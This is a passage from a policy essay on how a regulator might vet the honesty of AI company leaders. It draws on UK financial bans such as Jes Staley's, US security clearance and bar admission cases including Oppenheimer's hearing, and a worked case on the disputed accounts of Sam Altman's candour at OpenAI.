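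Both statements were therefore wrong, but the FCA also had to prove that Staley was reckless, meaning that he knowingly took an unreasonable risk. His barrister accepted that approving the letter was unreasonable if Staley knew it might mislead the FCA, so the tribunal had to decide what he knew. It found that he knew the statements were inaccurate, according to Fountain Court's *Landmark decision on integrity in financial services cases* (2025). The FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025) adds that he had a clear motive to play down the friendship and no reason at the time to expect the emails to come out.

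Staley's record also counted against him. Regulators had fined him £642,430 in 2018 over his response to a whistleblower's letter. That case involved a lack of care rather than integrity, so it was weak evidence of dishonesty. But the tribunal thought that someone who had already been investigated would be especially careful about what he approved, according to Lewis Silkin's *Upper Tribunal upholds ban from financial services industry senior management roles* (2025).

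The tribunal upheld the ban but cut the fine to £1.1 million because Barclays had since decided to withhold shares he might otherwise have received.

The tribunal also criticized the FCA for keeping poor records of its phone calls with Barclays' chairman. The two sides remembered the calls differently, which made it hard to establish what the FCA had asked. Whether an answer is misleading can depend on the question, so an AI regulator should put its important questions in writing.

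### Lying to the regulator

Dishonesty towards the regulator is arguably the most useful evidence of character it can get. The regulator knows what it asked and what the person said, so it only has to establish whether the answer was false and whether the person knew it was. For instance, one part of the case against the wealth manager Thomas Kalaris depended on his answers to four interview questions. In *Saranac Partners Limited v The Financial Conduct Authority*, the Upper Tribunal found three of the answers less than candid and one dishonest.

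Such a lie, like the finance director's false answer about her old job, is recent and deceives the people who would rely on a leader's reports of failed tests. So the regulator doesn't need to explain how adultery or a driving offence might lead to a hidden safety failure.

But this evidence is much more useful for incriminating people than for clearing them. Suppose 5% of leaders are dishonest, and vetting catches 30% of them in a false answer but also wrongly flags 2% of honest leaders for mistakes that look like lies. A flagged leader then has about a 44% chance of being dishonest. For a leader who isn't flagged, the chance falls only from 5% to about 3.6%, because most dishonest people either tell the truth when a lie would be easy to detect or lie where nobody can check.

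The main objection to judging people on their answers is that it rewards polished witnesses. A nervous engineer who guesses at a date can look evasive, while an executive with good lawyers can give accurate answers that leave a false impression.

The law firm Kingsley Napley (2019) describes how someone can lose their job for performing poorly as a witness. A banker at Jefferies brought a disability discrimination claim against the bank and lost, and the employment tribunal called much of his evidence evasive or not credible. Jefferies then dismissed him for dishonesty. DWF's *It can be fair to dismiss an FCA approved person* reports that an appeal tribunal held that the bank could rely on those findings but should have given him a hearing when he appealed against his dismissal. The banker may well have lied, but a truthful person who came across badly could also have been dismissed.

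The Frensham case offers evidence both for and against the view that tribunals reward polished testimony. Frensham would not say that he had intended to have sex with a 15-year-old, although a full confession would have helped him. The tribunal took this as a sign that he was saying what he really believed, so it did not simply reward polish. But it also decided, partly because of the same answers, that he lacked genuine remorse, whereas a well-coached witness would have expressed remorse convincingly.

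Staley had senior barristers and long experience of dealing with regulators, and neither saved him once the tribunal had the emails. A regulator can therefore meet much of the objection by relying on false statements that documents contradict, and giving little weight to whether someone seems sincere. This would let some skilled liars through, particularly those who avoid writing things down. (In 2015 Epstein advised Staley to stop emailing him and use the phone.)

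Regulators can also misjudge integrity. The FCA and PRA decided to ban Stuart Forsyth, who ran a small insurer, and fine him £154,498 in a dispute over the company's employment of his wife. Brogden (2021), in *Stuart Forsyth v the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulatory Authority*, reports that the Upper Tribunal set the fine aside and found that he had not failed to act with integrity. In another case, the tribunal asked the FCA to reconsider its ban on Markos Markou, the head of a mortgage broker, but the Court of Appeal sided with the FCA. Regulators should be slow to treat their own reading of someone's motives as fact, since even courts can disagree about the same person.

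A hostile government that wanted to remove an AI executive could also ask her hundreds of questions about her friendships, travel and political donations, and then call any mistake a lie. To prevent this, the law could let the regulator count a false answer against her only if the question was relevant to her job and she had already seen the evidence against her answer and had a chance to correct it.

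## The dispute over Sam Altman's candour as a worked case

The best documented dispute over an AI leader's honesty concerns Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Several former colleagues have testified that he misled people, and he has testified that he is honest. No court has decided who is right. An AI regulator would often face cases like this, with many accusations and few agreed facts, so this one is a good test of the methods other sectors use.

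### From the dismissal to the verdict

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving because the board had concluded he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The company mentioned a "deliberative review process" but gave no examples. The directors who dismissed him were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, the head of the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a policy researcher.

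Altman returned within a week, after a staff revolt. The Mendocino Voice (2026), which covered his later testimony, reported that he had insisted on a new board that "would work with me". Of the four who dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept a seat. That December, OpenAI (2023) said that two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, had chosen the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened.

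WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary that attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the company's finances. The old board had acted without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond to its concerns. WilmerHale found that the board had the right to dismiss him but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board expressed full confidence in him.

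According to the summary, the November statement was also an accurate account of the old board's reasons. But a board can describe its reasons accurately and still be wrong about the facts, and the summary leaves open whether Altman had misled anyone. "Did not mandate removal" could mean that he was candid, or that he misled the directors in ways a board could forgive. The full report might settle this, but OpenAI had not released it by February 2026, when PYMNTS's *Musk Moves to Exclude Law Firm's OpenAI Probe From Jury* (2026) appeared.

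Toner gave the first detailed public account from the old board in May 2024. According to *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024), she said Altman had withheld information for years and had sometimes lied outright. She said the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman lied to other directors to get her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that was more favourable to OpenAI's rival Anthropic than to OpenAI.

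In April 2026 The New Yorker published a 16,000-word investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which they discussed in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). According to Tech Brew, it drew on memos by Sutskever and more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic. The reporters described the material as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations" (quoted in Semafor, *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness*, 2026). But Tom's Guide's *'Almost a sociopathic lack of concern'* noted that the investigation had no single "smoking gun" and that some insiders strongly defended Altman.

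Three weeks later Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland, California. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now has a rival AI company, accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying its nonprofit mission. He wanted the court to remove both men.

Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). His document for the board was 52 pages long. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, said Altman had told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that McCauley said the directors had "real doubts" that they could trust what Altman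 told them.

Altman rejected these accounts, testifying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). When Musk's lawyer asked whether he had misled people in business, he answered, "I do not think so", according to DW. He attributed his dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust.

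Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified that Altman had been honest in all their direct dealings. Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, said Altman had been forthright about his conflicts of interest. OpenAI's lead lawyer accused Musk's side of resorting to "character assassination" instead of proving its claims, The Standard reported.

On 18 May 2026 the jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed Musk's claims (Associated Press, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jury did not rule on the merits (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026), so the verdict does not settle whether Altman was dishonest. A ruling on the merits might not have settled that either, because the main claims were about whether OpenAI's leaders broke a charitable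 trust and enriched themselves.

Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026) reports that Altman was still running OpenAI in October, when he answered questions about the year's executive departures and his lack of equity in the company.

### Who gains from being believed

Nearly everyone who has given evidence about Altman has something at stake.

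| Person | Account | Possible bias |
|---|---|---|
| Toner and McCauley | He misled the board | They left the board when he returned |
| Sutskever | He showed a pattern of lying | He founded a rival company but owns part of OpenAI |
| Murati | He was not always honest | She co-founded a rival company |
| Amodei | His notes record alleged deceptions | He runs a rival company |
| Musk | Altman is a liar | He owns a rival company and was suing Altman |
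| Achiam | Altman was honest with him | He works for OpenAI |
| Taylor | Altman was open about his conflicts | He chairs OpenAI's board |
| Altman | He is honest | He could have lost his job |

In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the jury hear about Musk's AI company because his "credibility and potential financial incentives are directly at issue".

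Some facts about the critics' interests make their accounts more credible. Sutskever valued his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, so he stood to lose a great deal if his testimony damaged the company. Murati said she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023 and had pressed the board for a fuller justification, so it is hard to dismiss her as someone who simply wanted him gone. Amodei wrote his notes while at OpenAI, before he had a rival company to promote.

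Changes of mind are also easy to misread. Sutskever came to regret his part in the dismissal and supported Altman's return, but he testified that he supported it to save the company, and he did not withdraw the accusation. D'Angelo's change of mind perhaps helps Altman more, because he voted for the dismissal and then joined the new board's unanimous decision in 2024 that Altman was the right leader. But a director can think someone is the right leader without thinking he was always candid.

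### How many separate accounts there are

Musk's lawyer cited eight witnesses who said that Altman had misled or lied to others. Their accounts should count for less than eight independent ones because some of them appear to be connected. Toner testified that the board's decision began partly with Sutskever confiding his concerns. The board then asked Sutskever for his memo, and he had been discussing Altman's removal with Murati "for a long time". The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* confirms that the memo included screenshots. If Murati supplied some of them, his account relies partly on her evidence.

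But some of these witnesses' evidence was independent. The directors knew what Altman had told them, and Murati described his dealings with her. Amodei had left OpenAI by the end of 2020, according to Fortune (2025), so his notes can't have come out of the 2023 dispute. If they describe the same kind of conduct, they may be the best corroboration in the file. A regulator would still need to read them in full and check that nobody had added to them later.

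The evidence for Altman has a similar weakness. Achiam was not on the board, so he and the directors could both be right about their own experiences. The letter that most of the staff signed in 2023 is strong evidence that they wanted Altman back, but few of them would have known what he had told the directors. Murati's accusation is also hard to test with character witnesses, because at least some people would have found Altman honest whether he told everyone the same thing or told different people different things.

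Some of the harshest material adds little evidence about Altman's honesty. In a 2025 court filing, one of 12 former employees called him a "person of low integrity" (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*). That is an opinion, and a regulator would have to find out what he did to prompt it. Murati's memo of September 2022 is specific and predates the dismissal, but in the published extracts she complains about panic, chaos and lack of focus, which bear more on Altman's competence as a manager than on his honesty.

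### Four incidents worth checking

The allegation most relevant to AI safety, made by Musk's lawyer, is that Altman released OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. An expert on nonprofits testified that no board should accept such conduct, but he assumed the allegation was true, and the verdict didn't decide whether it was. Such a statement would be serious evidence of dishonesty if Altman knew the model needed a review, but an honest mistake if he was repeating advice he believed.

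The accusation about the launch of ChatGPT is different because it is that Altman failed to tell the board, not that he told it something false. Shivon Zilis, a former director, also testified that the board was extremely concerned about the lack of communication. She works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, but Toner had given much the same account two years earlier. It remains unclear whether Altman had a duty to tell the board. His failure to mention the launch would be much worse if he had promised to report it than if he had thought it was minor.

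Altman's statement to the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI is the closest thing in the file to a false answer to officials. At trial he confirmed that he has an indirect interest through Y Combinator, a start-up investor he used to run, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Whether his statement was false depends on the meaning of an ordinary word, as in the dispute over "close relationship" in Jes Staley's case. It was accurate if "equity" meant shares of his own, but it could have misled senators who wanted to know whether he would profit from OpenAI's success. A regulator would ask how large the interest was and whether he had it in mind when he answered.

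The last incident concerns OpenAI's exit agreements, under which departing staff could lose their equity if they criticized the company. Altman wrote in 2024 that he had not known about this and should have. He also said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity. His claim that he didn't know is easier to check than most of the accusations, because it can be tested by finding out whether he received documents containing the threat. Even if he did, a busy chief executive may not have read them.

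### The same file under three systems

The results below are illustrations based on the public record, not predictions of what any agency would decide about Altman.

In a security clearance case, an adjudicator would probably begin with the guideline on personal conduct. They would first want to see the questionnaire Altman had filled in. If he described his dismissal fully and named the people who disputed his account, that would count in his favour. Investigators would then interview his accusers and his defenders.

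The adjudicator could treat the passage of time and OpenAI's stronger policy on conflicts of interest as mitigating. But if the interviews only repeated the testimony from the trial, the accusations made under oath might well leave enough doubt for the adjudicator to refuse a clearance. Almost any leader with this many credible accusers would struggle to get one, whether or not the accusers were right.

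If a British bank wanted to hire Altman as its chief executive, it would have to ask OpenAI for a reference as part of the fit and proper assessment. The regulators would ask to see WilmerHale's full report, because the published summary doesn't answer their main question. They would also ask him to respond to specific incidents, which WilmerHale found the old board had not done.

The standard is lower than for a clearance, so the regulators might approve him with conditions. Documents at the trial showed he had billions of dollars invested in companies that worked with OpenAI. He said he had disclosed his conflicts and generally recused himself, and Taylor supported him on disclosure. The regulators could require independent directors to approve any deal with such companies, which would reduce the risk without a finding that he had been dishonest.

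If Altman already held the post and the regulators wanted to ban him, they would have the burden of proof. They would have to show, for example, that he made a particular false statement about GPT-4 Turbo and knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The board's conclusion that he was "not consistently candid" would not be enough alone, and the public record probably isn't strong enough either.

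A disqualification list modelled on American banking and brokerage rules would not disqualify Altman, because the file contains no criminal conviction, court finding of fraud or ban by a regulator. His dismissal, which the company reversed within a week, would not count, and neither would Musk's failed lawsuit. Even if Musk had won, a civil judgment for breach of charitable trust might not have been on the list.

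The same record could therefore lead to a refusal, a conditional approval or no action. An AI law that left the standard of proof vague would let officials choose the result they wanted.

### What compulsory powers could add

The board had Sutskever's document but did not investigate fully or hear Altman's side. The New Yorker's reporters interviewed more than 100 people, but they could not force anyone to answer or hand over a complete set of messages.

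The lawsuit went further, because it produced sworn testimony and internal documents that OpenAI had not published. But the lawyers were trying to win a case about a charity, so they had no reason to investigate every dispute between Altman and his board neutrally. The judge also had to keep evidence from the jury if nobody could properly test it. She excluded a newspaper article about Altman's removal, and she excluded WilmerHale's findings partly because they would have required a "mini-trial" about the investigation. A regulator could read all this material and decide how much weight to give it.

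A regulator with the power to compel documents could trace what happened to GPT-4 Turbo. It could ask for the rules on safety reviews at the time, the advice from lawyers and safety staff, and every message in which Altman discussed whether the model needed a review. It could also get the full conversations behind Sutskever's screenshots, which show only what someone chose to capture. Board minutes might reveal what Altman had promised to report before ChatGPT came out, and Y Combinator's records could show what he stood to gain from OpenAI when he spoke to the Senate.

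The regulator might not get WilmerHale's report, because communications between a company and its lawyers are often legally privileged. It could still interview the same witnesses and obtain the underlying business documents, most of which would not become privileged just because a law firm had read them.

Such powers are not enough if officials use them to answer a different question. The attorneys general of California and Delaware investigated OpenAI in 2025 and did not object to its restructuring. Their decisions concerned the company's legal form, so they are weak evidence about whether Altman was candid with the old board.

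In November 2023, a regulator could also have told OpenAI to preserve its messages and questioned Altman and the directors separately, before years of interviews and litigation shaped their accounts. Those early answers might have been the best available evidence about conversations that nobody recorded.

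## What hearing a vetted person is owed, and who should decide

OpenAI's old board dismissed Sam Altman without first letting him respond to its concerns. Private boards can often do this. An American agency that removed a chief executive the same way would probably lose in court, because the Constitution bars the government from taking someone's liberty or property without "due process of law", which usually means a fair hearing.

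At a fair hearing, the person gets notice of the charge, sees the evidence and can question their accusers. Someone with no stake in the outcome decides the case and gives reasons, and the person can appeal.

Suppose a chief executive is accused of hiding a failed safety test. If she is notified only that she "lacked candour", she won't know which of forty board meetings to look up. If she never sees the email behind the charge, she can't point out that its attachment reported the failure. Questioning her accuser might show that he was on leave that week and heard the story from a friend. A detailed notice, the evidence and a chance to question her accuser won't help if the official deciding the case already wants her gone, and without written reasons an appeal court can't tell whether that official considered her answers.

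Existing systems grant these protections unevenly.

| Protection | Clearance for a US contractor's employee | US licence to practise law | UK ban from finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of the charge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sight of the evidence | Yes, except secret material | Usually | Yes, including material that undermines the case |
| Questioning accusers | Usually, except confidential sources | Yes, if the case depends on them | Yes, at the tribunal |
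| Neutral decision-maker | A Defense Department judge | A committee of lawyers | A committee separate from the investigators |
| Reasons | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Appeal | Mostly inside the department | To the state's highest court | A full rehearing by a tribunal |

### What the Supreme Court has held

William Greene was the general manager of a company that made equipment for the US Navy. In 1953 the government revoked his security clearance over alleged Communist associations, many of which dated from his first marriage. He lost his job and became a draughtsman on about a quarter of his old salary. At his hearings the government called no witnesses and relied on informants whose statements he never saw.

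In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court ruled for Greene because neither Congress nor the president had clearly authorized a programme in which people lost their jobs on the word of accusers they could not question. The Court did not decide whether the Constitution would allow such a programme if it were clearly authorized. President Eisenhower responded with an executive order that gives contractors' staff a hearing and usually lets them question their accusers, with exceptions that mainly protect intelligence sources.

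The Court went further for people seeking a professional licence. Nathan Willner passed New York's bar exam in 1936, but a character committee repeatedly refused to admit him. He said the refusals stemmed partly from a lawyer's accusations, and that the committee had promised him a meeting with the lawyer, which never took place. In *Willner v. Committee on Character and Fitness* (1963), the Court held that the Constitution itself entitled him to a hearing at which he could confront his accusers.

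An earlier case limited what a character committee may count against an applicant. Rudolph Schware had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, used false names and been arrested several times without being convicted. New Mexico refused to let him take its bar exam in 1953, although he had left the party in 1940 and people who knew him thought highly of him. In *Schware v. Board of Bar Examiners* (1957), the Court ruled that a requirement for entering a profession must have a "rational connection" with a person's fitness to practise it. *The Other Bar Hurdle* (Hudson and Gemignani, 2022), a survey of character checks on lawyers, says this is still the standard.

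Clearances are different because of *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan was a labourer at a base that serviced nuclear submarines. The Navy refused him a clearance because of criminal convictions and a past drinking problem, then dismissed him because his job required one. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to three, that the appeals board for federal workers could not review whether the refusal was right. The board could check only matters such as whether the job needed a clearance and whether the Navy had followed the proper steps. The majority reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance and that outsiders are poorly placed to predict who might leak secrets.

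But Egan had argued that the Navy misjudged him, not that it violated his constitutional rights. A few months later, in *Webster v. Doe*, the Court allowed constitutional claims from a man the CIA had dismissed after he told it he was gay.

### Why an AI leader's case resembles a licence case

A security clearance gives someone access to the government's own secrets, but a founder who runs an AI company already has her job and her voting shares, and the company owns the models. If the government bars her, it takes away a livelihood and perhaps property. Courts would therefore have good reason to follow *Schware* and *Willner* rather than *Egan*.

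Government lawyers could answer that the weights of a frontier model may be as dangerous as any military secret. Congress could also describe the vetting as a national security decision, which might persuade judges to defer to it. No court has ruled on the question. The argument seems stronger for an unreleased model that could help someone build a weapon than for one that millions of customers already use.

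American courts decide how much of a hearing someone is owed using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). They weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how far added safeguards would reduce it, and what those safeguards would cost the government. A founder could lose control of a company worth billions, and her case might depend on a conversation that two people remember differently. Questioning witnesses helps most in that kind of dispute. The expense would be small because a regulator would hold few such hearings.

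Delay is a more serious drawback, since a dishonest founder could do a lot of damage while the lawyers prepare. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988). Bank regulators had suspended the president of a small Iowa bank without a prior hearing, after a grand jury charged him with fraud. The law entitled him to a hearing within 30 days of asking for one and a decision within another 60. The Court unanimously found this quick enough.

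An AI regulator could copy that timetable. But the Court relied partly on the grand jury's charges, which showed that someone outside the agency had found the suspicion credible. A regulator acting on an engineer's tip would lack that check, so the law might require a judge to approve an emergency suspension within a few days.

### From warning notice to tribunal

When the FCA wants to ban someone from British finance, it first sends a warning notice with its reasons. The person has at least 14 days to respond, and can see both the evidence the FCA relies on and other material that might undermine its case. Committee members who took no part in the investigation then decide whether to impose the ban. If they do, the person gets a decision notice and has 28 days to take the case to the Upper Tribunal.

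The tribunal hears the case afresh instead of just checking the committee's reasoning, and it can consider evidence the FCA never had. It can set a different fine, but if it disagrees with a ban, it can only send the decision back to the FCA with its findings. The ban normally doesn't take effect until the tribunal process ends.

This gives the accused person more protection than almost any American vetting process. US bank regulators also have to give notice and hold a hearing before permanently removing a banker, but the agency's own leaders make the final decision, and the appeals court does not rehear the witnesses.

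The British process is slow. Barclays sent its letter about Jes Staley and Jeffrey Epstein in October 2019, and the tribunal ruled in June 2025. Staley had left Barclays by then, so the delay did little harm to the bank. But in that time an AI developer could build several generations of models under a leader the regulator had already found unfit. The British rehearing would suit AI better if it were combined with the American timetable for suspensions.

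### Hidden witnesses and private files

Engineers who report their chief executive often have reason to want anonymity. A regulator can usually protect them by treating what they say as a lead. If an engineer says that someone removed a failed test from a board report, investigators can get both versions of the report and base the case on them.

Sometimes a witness's account is the only evidence. British courts can hear secret evidence in some national security cases with the help of a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who sees the evidence and challenges it on behalf of the accused. But the advocate usually can't discuss the case with the accused after seeing the evidence, and so may never learn facts that would rebut it, such as that the accused was in hospital that day.

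In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that terrorism suspects under restrictions resembling house arrest must be told enough of the case against them to give their advocate useful instructions. An AI regulator could adopt the same minimum. Telling someone "In March you told a colleague to remove a failed test from a board report" would meet it, but saying only "A confidential source doubts your candour" would not. If even a short summary would identify the witness, the regulator should have to either name the witness with their consent or drop the charge.

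Vetting also produces a file that could do harm even if the person passes. In *NASA v. Nelson* (2011), scientists and engineers at a space laboratory objected to background checks in which they were asked about drug treatment and their references were invited to comment on their honesty, finances and mental stability. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed the questions, partly because the law limited who could see the answers. It assumed, without deciding, that people have some constitutional right to keep such information private.

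Four years later the US government revealed that hackers had stolen background investigation records on 21.5 million people. Files on AI leaders would be far fewer but more valuable, both to foreign spies and to any official who wanted leverage over a company. Secure storage would help, but not collecting sensitive information is safer. Adultery and old debts are weak evidence of how someone will run an AI company, so there is a strong case for not asking about them.

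### Punishing beliefs

Character tests have often excluded people for who they were or what they thought. Hudson and Gemignani describe how American bar authorities used these tests against Black applicants, women, immigrants from Eastern Europe and, in the 1950s and 1960s, Communists.

George Anastaplo refused on principle to tell the Illinois bar whether he had ever been a member of the Communist Party. Illinois kept him out for refusing to answer, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1961. Officials could therefore punish him over an irrelevant question without showing that he was a Communist or that Communists made bad lawyers. The Court narrowed this power in 1971.

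The same thing could happen to an AI executive who declined to discuss her political donations. A law could prevent it by listing subjects that vetting officers may not ask about or consider, such as lawful political activity, views on AI regulation and criticism of the government.

Officials can also punish speech indirectly. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group alleged that the head of New York's Department of Financial Services had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it because of its views. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. That department now houses New York's AI office. The case shows why a power to vet AI leaders would need limits even at an experienced regulator, though it doesn't show that the department would abuse that power.

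### The Oppenheimer hearing

J. Robert Oppenheimer led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. By 1953 he was a consultant to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American nuclear weapons programme. His advice against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb had made him enemies, including the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss.

In November 1953 a former congressional aide, William Borden, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The AEC suspended his clearance and sent him a letter listing 24 charges. Nearly all concerned Communist friends, relatives and causes, mostly from before or during the Second World War. The government had known about much of this for years, and the AEC had cleared him in 1947. The last charge was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb and discouraged other scientists from working on it.

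A board of three heard Oppenheimer's case in April and May 1954, after spending a week reading FBI files with the AEC's lawyer, Roger Robb. Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see the files because they had no clearance. Robb surprised Oppenheimer with transcripts of conversations from 1943. Meanwhile, the FBI tapped Oppenheimer's phones and gave Strauss reports of his discussions with his lawyers.

Some of the evidence against Oppenheimer was serious. In 1943, partly to protect a friend, he had told army security officers a false story about an attempt to get information for the Soviet Union. He admitted at the hearing that he had lied. A lie to security officials is strong evidence about integrity, but this one was 11 years old, and nobody had shown that he had leaked anything since.

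The physicist Edward Teller testified that he thought Oppenheimer was loyal but would feel safer with the country's vital interests in other hands. Teller may have been sincere, but he had also championed the hydrogen bomb against Oppenheimer's advice, and that dispute was behind the last charge.

The board agreed that Oppenheimer was loyal but recommended by two votes to one against restoring his clearance. On 29 June the AEC's commissioners voted four to one to deny it. The majority cited his associations and "fundamental defects" in his character, and did not rely on his advice about the hydrogen bomb. Strauss, who had helped start the case and choose the board, voted with them. Oppenheimer's contract was due to expire the next day, so the AEC could have ended his access by not renewing it.

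In December 2022, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the Atomic Energy Commission's decision to revoke the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had died in 1967. She did so because the commission had broken its own rules, and she pointed to later evidence that the process was biased. She did not rule on whether he should have kept his clearance.

Oppenheimer formally had many of the protections of a fair hearing. He received written charges, lawyers represented him and questioned witnesses, and the commissioners published their reasons. But the board had read files that his side could not see, and a man with a grudge against him helped decide the case. The finding about his character also let the commissioners remove a troublesome adviser without defending their policy. An AI executive who argued with the government about military uses of a model could face the same treatment.

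### Clearances as punishment

In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the security clearances of a group of named people, including Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Hillary Clinton and New York's attorney general, Letitia James, according to ACLU of DC's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026). The group also included Mark Zaid, a lawyer who had represented whistleblowers. Another 37 officials lost their clearances that August, according to PBS's *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney*.

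Zaid sued, and in December 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) stopped the government from applying the order to him. Judge Amir Ali found that Zaid would probably succeed on his claims of retaliation for speech and denial of due process. According to Nonprofit Issues' *DC Court enjoins revocation of security clearance*, the injunction was aimed at the use of summary revocation to penalize lawyers for the clients they represent. The government appealed in January 2026.

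Trump also issued executive orders against law firms associated with his political rivals. The orders sought to suspend their lawyers' security clearances, cancel government contracts and restrict access to federal buildings. Some firms made deals with the administration, but the four that sued all won in the lower courts, according to States United's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2026). In the first of these rulings, *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Howell (2025) wrote that no earlier president had issued orders like these.

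The appeals court in Washington heard the law firms' cases on 14 May 2026. A government lawyer argued that judges cannot review the president's reason for revoking a clearance, even if the reason is someone's race, religion or refusal to pay a $1 million bribe (Foretek, 2026, *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*). Neomi Rao, one of the three judges, questioned whether precedent allowed the court to resolve the clearance dispute, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders*.

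The firms' lawyer, Paul Clement, gave the example of a Perkins Coie lawyer who got a clearance in February 2025 after an exhaustive individual review, then lost it weeks later along with everyone else at the firm. The Texas Lawbook quotes him as saying there was "no precedent for that". His example shows that a careful investigation gives someone little protection if a political leader can override it afterwards.

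Disputes like these have continued. In August 2026, Frank Kendall, a former Air Force Secretary, said he would sue to get his clearance back (Associated Press, *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration*, 2026). A divided appeals court in Virginia upheld an order that intelligence officers who lost their jobs over diversity assignments must be allowed to appeal (Law360, *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal*). The government then asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Feds Seek Full 4th Circ. Review Of DEI Firings Row*).

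Lower-court judges did step in, which is some comfort to anyone worried about political vetting. But Zaid waited about nine months for his injunction. By then an AI company might have replaced its chief executive, and winning in court wouldn't necessarily get her job back. A hearing before removal would protect her much better than a lawsuit afterwards.

### A government agency

A government agency could compel answers, see classified evidence and refuse permission to operate. In the United States it would also be close to politicians who might want something from the companies it oversees.

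The obvious home for AI expertise is the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The resulting story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the centre has only $10 million a year, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had earlier reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to two of the president's advisers.

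Both accounts rely on anonymous officials, and neither shows that anyone has altered a finding. Some people quoted by the Associated Press worry that this could happen, while others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. That second argument is reasonable for a body that tests models, since someone senior has to act on the results, but poor for a body that judges people, because a president may have strong feelings about who runs an AI company.

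The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models show how an agency can act with little process. OpenAI also changed a release at the government's request, and both companies thought the government's response was disproportionate to the safety problems it had identified, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay by a former White House adviser who was about to join OpenAI, complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a model approved.

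These decisions were about models, and a government may need to act quickly against a dangerous model. A decision about a person's honesty is rarely that urgent. If officials also had no published standard for integrity, the only way a chief executive would know to satisfy them might be to stay on good terms with the White House.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply chain risk, gives more reason for caution. In August 2026 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, found the government's actions "illegal and baseless" (FedScoop, *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*, 2026). She wrote that invoking national security was "not a blank check" to punish critics (quoted in Ahmadi, *Judge Says Pentagon Illegally Blacklisted Anthropic*, 2026). In a separate case, a divided appeals court in Washington held that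 the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Anthropic's models (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*).

Judges in the same dispute can evidently disagree about how far to trust the government's security claims. If the government could also have declared Anthropic's chief executive unfit, it would have had another way to pressure the company.

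Congress could give the power to a bipartisan commission whose members serve fixed terms, but that would help less than it once would have. In 2025 Trump dismissed members of several such commissions, including a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the Supreme Court let some of the dismissals at other agencies take effect while lawsuits continued.

### An industry body

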